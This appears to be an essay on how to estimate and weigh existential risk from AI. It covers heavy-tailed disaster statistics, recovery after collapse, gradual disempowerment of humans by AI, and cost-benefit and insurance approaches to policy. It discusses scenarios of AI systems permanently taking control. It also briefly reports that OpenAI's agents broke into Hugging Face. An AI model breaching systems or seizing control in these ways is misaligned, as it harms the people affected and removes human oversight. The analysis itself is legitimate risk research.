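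The Second World War killed an estimated 73 million people, about 3% of the world's population. West Germany and Japan had regained their pre-war output per person by the late 1950s and kept growing quickly, which suggests that a skilled population can replace ruined factories within a couple of decades. The effect of the two world wars on technology is more disputed. Governments paid for rapid work on radar, penicillin and computers, but they also diverted scientists and money from civilian research that might have achieved as much.

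The political effects of disasters are even harder to express in years. The First World War helped to bring about the Russian Revolution and the Second World War, during which the United States built the first nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons one day destroy civilisation, estimates of the output lost to the First World War will have left out its greatest harm.

### Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones

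Very large disasters are rare, so forecasters often estimate their frequency from that of smaller ones. The estimate depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If the decline is slow, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large disasters account for much of the total harm.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States where the average height is the same as today but heights follow a heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants do not exist.

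The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law. If *m* is the smallest event that the model covers, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is:

P(deaths > *x*) = (*x* / *m*)^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* determines how quickly events become rarer as their death tolls rise. A global catastrophe kills over 800 million people, which is 800,000 times as many as an event with 1,000 deaths. With an exponent of 1, an event that kills more than 1,000 people has a 1 in 800,000 chance of becoming a global catastrophe. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance is about 1 in 700 million.

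Researchers report exponents in different forms, which have to be converted before they can be compared. Clauset reports 1.53 for interstate wars, but his figure describes how common wars of each exact size are, so it corresponds to 0.53 in the formula above. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, report about 1.5 for conflicts over the past two thousand years. Their figure is the inverse of the exponent used here, which is therefore about 0.67. The table applies each exponent to events above 1,000 deaths, only to illustrate its effect.

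| Exponent | Chance of exceeding 1 million deaths | Chance of exceeding 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.67 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 700 million |

A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is impossible for war deaths because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore adjusted their model so that deaths could not exceed the world's population. They scaled the death tolls of past conflicts up to today's population and looked at conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths. The recorded average was about 18 million deaths, while their model gave about 37 million. The recorded average is lower because the largest wars that the model allows have not happened. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) finds that pandemic deaths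 also have an extremely heavy tail.

### Why past disasters cannot settle the exponent for AI

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the chance of a much larger disaster. titotal extended a power law that researchers had fitted to over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and got a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The pattern in the data covers about a thousandfold range of deaths, and extinction lies roughly ten million times beyond that range. If the line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) compared the power law with two other curves and found that they were also plausible.

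AI has caused far too few deaths for anyone to attempt this. Suppose there had been ten AI disasters with more than 1,000 deaths each, and researchers estimated an exponent of 1 from them. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the chance that the next such disaster became a global catastrophe could be anywhere from roughly 1 in 230 to 1 in 2.8 billion. Researchers would need data on about 1,000 such disasters to narrow that range to between 1 in 340,000 and 1 in 1.9 million.

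Records of mostly minor harms contain too few serious cases to indicate how bad the worst could be. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of the self-driving vehicle incidents it studied were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial".

An exponent based on today's systems may also be wrong for later ones. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AI incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the largest losses are growing. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) tested extrapolation on 21 language models. It applied a formula from earthquake research to the models' errors on easier questions to predict how many grave errors they would make on harder ones. The prediction was much too low for 17 models and much too high for none, because harder questions made errors of every size more severe. Wrong answers are very different from deaths,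 but forecasts of deaths could be too low for the same reason if people gave AI more dangerous work.

Such a change could take a long time to show up in the record. Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 one began every 6.2 years on average, but from 1940 to 2003 only every 12.8 years. This slowdown could be luck. When Clauset simulated a world where the risk of large wars never changes, 62% of the runs contained a period at least as long and as quiet. The calm would have to last about another century before he could confidently rule out luck. If the risk has not changed, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

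### What past recoveries can tell us

The other two quantities, the length of the delay and the chance that recovery fails, depend on how humanity would cope after a collapse. Jehn (2024) points out that recovery time depends on how complex a society was, how much it lost and what level it has to regain. He divides the history of civilisation into three transitions, from hunting and gathering to early farming, from early farming to pre-industrial society, and from pre-industrial to industrial society. Survivors who still had farms, tools and libraries would have much less to rebuild than those who had to start by domesticating plants. Jehn calls his estimates of recovery times very rough.

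Humanity has outlived every collapse of a civilisation so far, which is somewhat encouraging, but those collapses were local. *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* gives examples from Mesopotamia to the Songhai Empire in West Africa, and notes that the effects of Rome's fall lasted for centuries even though recovery came. Davies argues that severe crises used to stay within particular regions but can now be global.

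After a local collapse, survivors can learn from people elsewhere who have kept farming, trading and preserving knowledge. West Germany and Japan also rebuilt with American aid and access to foreign markets. After a global collapse, there might be nobody to provide such help.

No industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide, so nobody has seen one recover. Industrialisation began in Britain and spread from there, so we have only one independent case of this last step in a recovery. Survivors might find it harder to industrialise because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal and oil, or easier because they would have scrap metal, books and the knowledge that it can be done.

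Even if historians agreed on 20 comparable collapses, all followed by recovery, the 95% upper bound on the chance of not recovering would be 14%. That bound would apply to a global collapse only if recovery from it were as easy as from the others. Regaining the old level of technology would also not count as full recovery if the survivors rebuilt under a regime that nobody could ever remove.

### When "only a delay" is a long-range forecast

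Every setback therefore adds some existential risk. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AI causes a setback, and a 0.1% to 10% chance that humanity then fails to recover. Multiplying the two gives an existential risk of 0.005% to 0.5% from setbacks alone.

Half a percentage point is small for someone who puts existential risk at 20%, but it is more than the 0.12% that the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study ended at for all routes combined. To stay within that total, a sceptic who gives setbacks a 5% chance can put the chance of failed recovery at no more than 2.4%, and lower if AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. Calling a disaster "only a delay" is a forecast about the next few centuries, and it needs as much justification as any other forecast of that length.

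A long delay also leaves people exposed to natural hazards that a more advanced civilisation might have learned to prevent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious bound on the risk of natural extinction, 1 in 14,000 per year, implies a 7% chance of extinction during a 1,000-year delay, while their lowest bound, 1 in 870,000 per year, implies about 0.1%. The risk would probably be higher for a small, scattered population.

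A setback could also reduce the risk from AI, by frightening governments into action or destroying the factories that make advanced chips. In that case, the product of two probabilities would overstate the harm to humanity's future.

### Recoverable harms that add up

In the cases discussed so far, the permanent loss follows a single large disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the risk of such an abrupt, large-scale event "decisive" and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

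Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they read, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

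A healthier society might have survived the same attack. In terms of the earlier calculation, the accumulated harms could raise the chance of failed recovery from 0.1% to 10%, so an equally likely setback would contribute 100 times as much existential risk. A forecaster who studies each harm separately and assumes society is otherwise in good condition would miss this increase.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since many countries had severe COVID-19 outbreaks at once and still recovered.

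She also considers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She agrees that the complexity is real and argues that researchers should therefore monitor how harms combine and look for early signs of instability, partly through simulations. This could eventually help forecasters, but they would still need to know where the threshold for irreversible collapse lies, and there is no record of a society crossing it.

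Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to permanent loss that requires neither a triggering disaster nor an AI system that deliberately seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on human security forces, who may refuse orders. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears.

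Competition would then push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that did not. Countries would face similar pressure from military rivals. As wages shrank, people would have less influence as consumers. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive to citizens, as some states funded mainly by oil revenue already are.

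Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but might remain prosperous, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Economic output could grow rapidly in either case, so a forecaster who measured setbacks by lost output would see no delay, even if humanity were permanently losing control of its future. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking other quantities, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

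Critics could object that one part of society can correct another. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This would protect incomes but make it more important that the government kept acting in citizens' interests.

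Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People would notice what was happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps well before the technology arrives. So the future could branch or reverse instead of moving steadily towards disempowerment.

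This is a strong objection to treating the slide as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI-powered surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. Strikes and protests have power while employers and governments still need people, but may achieve little afterwards. Resistance could also start a war that was itself a setback, so it does not necessarily lower the total risk.

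### How much delay is one point of existential risk worth?

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares delay with permanent loss by asking how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. On its most conservative assumptions about how many people the nearby galaxies could support, each second of delay means losing over ten trillion potential lives. This might seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

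Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people today could realistically affect would last years or decades. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. He concludes that safety matters far more than speed. *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his title for the loss if humanity never spreads to the stars, although he was describing the loss from spreading late.

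The comparison assumes that creating more worthwhile lives makes the world better, that their value adds up across enormous numbers of people, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Bostrom thinks the conclusion can still hold if these assumptions are relaxed somewhat, including with some discounting of the future. But at a constant discount rate of 1% a year, moving the whole future back by one year lowers its value by about 1%, so a percentage point of existential risk is as bad as about one year of delay, rather than 10 million years.

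Bostrom also considers the view that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years on average, and preventing it is very important but does not outweigh everything else. The case for preventing it is stronger if some people alive today might live to benefit from very advanced technology. But speed would then matter too, since people who died of old age during a delay would miss those benefits.

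The assumed length of humanity's future and the discount rate determine whether the delay or the risk of never recovering matters more. Consider a disaster that delays civilisation by a century and has a 0.1% chance of preventing recovery. If humanity's future would last a billion years and we do not discount it, the delay reduces its expected value by one ten-millionth. The chance of failed recovery reduces it by about a thousandth, which is 10,000 times as much. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the delay reduces the future's value by about 63%, and the 0.1% chance of failure hardly matters.

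## Deciding with uncertain estimates

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows how likely an existential catastrophe is, and before people agree on how much the distant future matters. Leaving AI companies alone is also a decision, and how good a decision it is depends on the same unknown probability.

### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base restrictive policies on these probabilities. If someone gave an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for evidence before doing anything. They think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people could reject. For example, stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would certainly harm those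 companies and their users, so a government would owe them a better reason than a forecaster's guess.

A good track record is often a reason to trust a forecaster, but it is very weak evidence of how well they judge tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

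Narayanan and Kapoor also object that numbers disguise speculation. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking probabilities, which politicians then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts people can check, such as those of AI's effect on the economy.

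Critics reply that policymakers rely on an implicit probability even when they refuse to state one. A government that rejects an expensive safety measure is acting as if the risk were low or the measure ineffective. Stating a number at least lets others challenge it and see whether new evidence changes it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still insist that the public deserves an explanation along with the number.

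The uncertainty that undermines an estimate of 10% also undermines an estimate of 0.01%. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and that judgement depends on the same unknowns. They defend holding the case for restrictions to a higher standard by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reason to hesitate before restricting AI, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* notes that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

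### Finding the probability at which a measure pays

People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends "breakeven analysis" for regulators who cannot put a value on an important benefit. They calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then ask whether it could plausibly be that large.

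Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The US Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546–620 million, but could put a value on only $265–396 million of benefits. For the rule to break even, the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, would have to be worth between $150 million and $355 million.

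For an existential catastrophe, the hardest number to estimate is usually the probability, so we can solve for that instead. If the probability without the measure is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* times the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, times the loss. Setting this equal to the cost gives the break-even probability:

*p* = cost / (relative risk reduction × loss)

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and we value each life at $1 million, so the loss is $8,000 trillion. The table shows three imaginary measures that would each remove a tenth of the risk, and compares their break-even points with the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100.

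| Cost of measure | Break-even probability | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | Pays | Pays |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Does not pay | Pays |
| $50 trillion | 6.25% | Does not pay | Does not pay |

One forecast is eight times the other, but the choice between them affects only the decision about the $10 trillion measure. Better evidence about the probability could easily change that decision, but the $50 trillion measure would be worth its cost only if the evidence more than doubled the experts' figure.

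The other assumptions matter just as much. If each measure removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even points would be ten times as high, and the two forecasts would agree about all three measures. If each life were worth $10 million, the break-even points would be a tenth as high, and the forecasts would disagree only about the $50 trillion measure. Nobody has tested how well such measures prevent a catastrophe, so the risk reduction may be as hard to estimate as the probability.

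When information is missing, Sunstein suggests that regulators offer a "conditional justification", a statement of what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the cost. A government could say that the $10 trillion measure is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 1.25% and the measure removes at least a tenth of it. The public could then dispute either condition. This meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, although someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold.

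### What economists' calculations support

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value a 0.1-point reduction at $646 billion, counting only American lives at $7 million each and discounting at 7% a year. On those assumptions, the programme would be worth the full $400 billion if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

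They call 0.1 points "a low bar" but do not derive it. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. If that $10 billion cut the risk from AI by a tenth, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of an AI disaster of this size within the decade was above about 0.015%. Even someone fairly sceptical about AI risk could accept that spending.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, considers much larger sums. In the central case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, that unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. In most of the cases Jones considers, the best policy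 is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

Jones's equations also imply that, with the other central assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. That is eight times the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2050, but only about a fifth of the AI experts'. Jones's simulations draw the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, so very few of them use a figure as low as the superforecasters'. The result that large spending is usually worthwhile is therefore much more persuasive to someone who already thinks the risk is around 1%.

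### Where the calculation can mislead

The probability in the formula has to be the risk if the measure is not taken. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 3% may already be assuming that governments will act, in which case using 3% would understate the benefit of acting.

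The calculation can also produce extreme answers when the loss is vast. If we count a thousand trillion future people as well as those alive now, and still value each life at $1 million, the break-even point for the $10 trillion measure falls from 1.25% to about one in 10 million. Almost any effective measure then seems worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

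Shulman and Thornley also think democracies cannot base policy on such an argument, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. They avoid this by basing the value of safety on what people alive today will pay for it. That removes the most extreme conclusions, but it leaves out much of what makes an existential catastrophe different from other disasters that kill billions. Pascal's problem does not justify ignoring a 1% risk, since people sensibly insure their houses against less likely fires.

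Valuing lives is contentious even when future people are left out. Economists usually calculate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, if people will pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value of a life is $9 million. Applying a similar value to a much larger risk is harder to justify. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person. Jones's model accounts for this by assuming that giving up each additional dollar of income hurts more than giving up the last. Neither approach puts a value on avoiding permanent disempowerment, which might leave everybody alive.

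A measure may also increase the risk. For example, restrictions in one country could move AI development to a less careful one. If a measure is equally likely to reduce the risk by a tenth or increase it by a tenth, its expected reduction is zero, and no probability of catastrophe would justify paying for it. A higher estimate of the risk makes the good outcome better and the bad outcome worse by the same amount. People who disagree about whether restrictions would reduce the risk would do better to argue about the effects of restrictions than about P(doom).

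### Ranges and precaution

Some philosophers and economists think a single probability overstates how much we know. They distinguish risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to existential risk from AI. A forecaster who accepts the distinction might give a range, such as 0.38% to 3%, without claiming that any figure within it is the most likely.

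A range is enough to decide about any measure whose break-even point lies outside it. This is true of the $100 billion and $50 trillion measures, but not the $10 trillion one, whose break-even point is 1.25%. That measure would lose about $7 trillion if the risk were 0.38%, and gain $14 trillion if it were 3%. Decision-makers then need another rule, such as minimising the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the result of their choice and that of the best choice. The largest possible regret is about $7 trillion if they adopt the measure and $14 trillion if they reject it, so this rule favours adopting it.

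The argument for ranges is that they avoid false precision and show which decisions are sensitive to the uncertainty. But the ends of a range need as much justification as a single estimate, and under the regret rule they strongly influence the decision. If someone persuaded the government to extend the range to 10%, the possible regret would be $30 trillion from rejecting the $50 trillion measure and about $47 trillion from adopting it, so the government would reject it. Extending the range to 20% would reverse that decision, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

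Under precautionary rules, governments usually should not wait for proof before acting against serious or irreversible harm. This approach is attractive for existential catastrophe because a government can later lift an unnecessary restriction on AI, but nobody can undo an extinction.

A strict precautionary rule is hard to apply when every option could be disastrous. Delaying AI might also delay medical treatments, and the resulting deaths would be irreversible too. If restrictions could increase existential risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the rule would require governments both to impose them and to avoid them. Precaution more clearly supports cheap, reversible measures, such as monitoring AI systems or funding safety research, because they are less likely to cause irreversible harm.

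Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might be one, because it would also prevent ordinary theft. But a policy chosen because it is worthwhile at a risk of 0.01% may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. A government that considered only policies worthwhile at 0.01% would be acting as if the low estimate were correct whenever the two estimates justified different policies.

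### Insurance and liability

Governments have more options for recoverable harms, because someone will still be there to pay for the damage and learn from it. One option is insurance, in which insurers collect premiums from many customers and pay the few who suffer losses. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of AI, and the losses are independent, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will very rarely face more than twenty. If the companies all use the same AI model and a single fault would affect them all, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion at once.

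Insurers have so far offered little cover compared with the possible losses. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers that specialise in AI, which have an interest in selling more cover, say the biggest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers often set terms by testing an AI model in simulations to see how likely it is to make errors. The tests let them estimate the probability of ordinary failures, but not of a catastrophe unlike anything in the tests.

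Many insurers are also excluding AI from existing policies. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of filings does not show how many customers have lost cover. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that such exclusions are not yet common in insurance against cyberattacks. A typical policy covers unauthorised access to the victim's computers whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. The company that ran the agent may find it harder to get its own insurer to cover the damage it has to pay for.

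Anthropic's share prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If the disaster were recoverable, a government could pay the remainder, as some people in the industry have proposed. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If people survived but AI systems had permanently taken control, a payout could not restore people's control over their future.

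Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. But the company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing the $8,000 trillion loss in the earlier example. The expected loss to the world is $80 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the danger completely.

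Responsibility can also be hard to assign after smaller accidents. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that one company may develop a system, another test it and a third use it. But courts can work out who is responsible over a series of cases, and companies can correct their mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the breach, and both companies could still improve their defences. An accident like that can also warn people about larger dangers, but nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and correct the mistakes afterwards.

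### Numerical limits on risk

Regulators in some industries also set limits on how likely an accident may be. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine accident probabilities with strict guarantees against unacceptable events. They suggest a similar system for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Strict guarantees would be harder to obtain for AI, because developers do not fully understand how their systems work.

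AI companies had not reached this point in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly published measurements of what their systems could do, which Touzet and colleagues consider only a starting point. A company can use such measurements to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but it cannot compare them with a break-even probability. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model large-scale risks. The British government's National Risk Register places dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad categories of likelihood and impact.

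Regulators could use experience to check whether the risk of recoverable harms was below a set limit. If 1,000 companies used AI agents for four months without a serious accident, a regulator could be 95% confident that the average yearly chance of one was below 1% per company, provided that accidents were independent and the risk stayed constant. Showing that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe was below one in a million by the same method would take about 3 million years without one.

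A regulator would therefore have to rely on an argument that the system was safe. Even if the argument had only a 1% chance of being unsound, and the yearly risk in that case were 1%, this would add a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.
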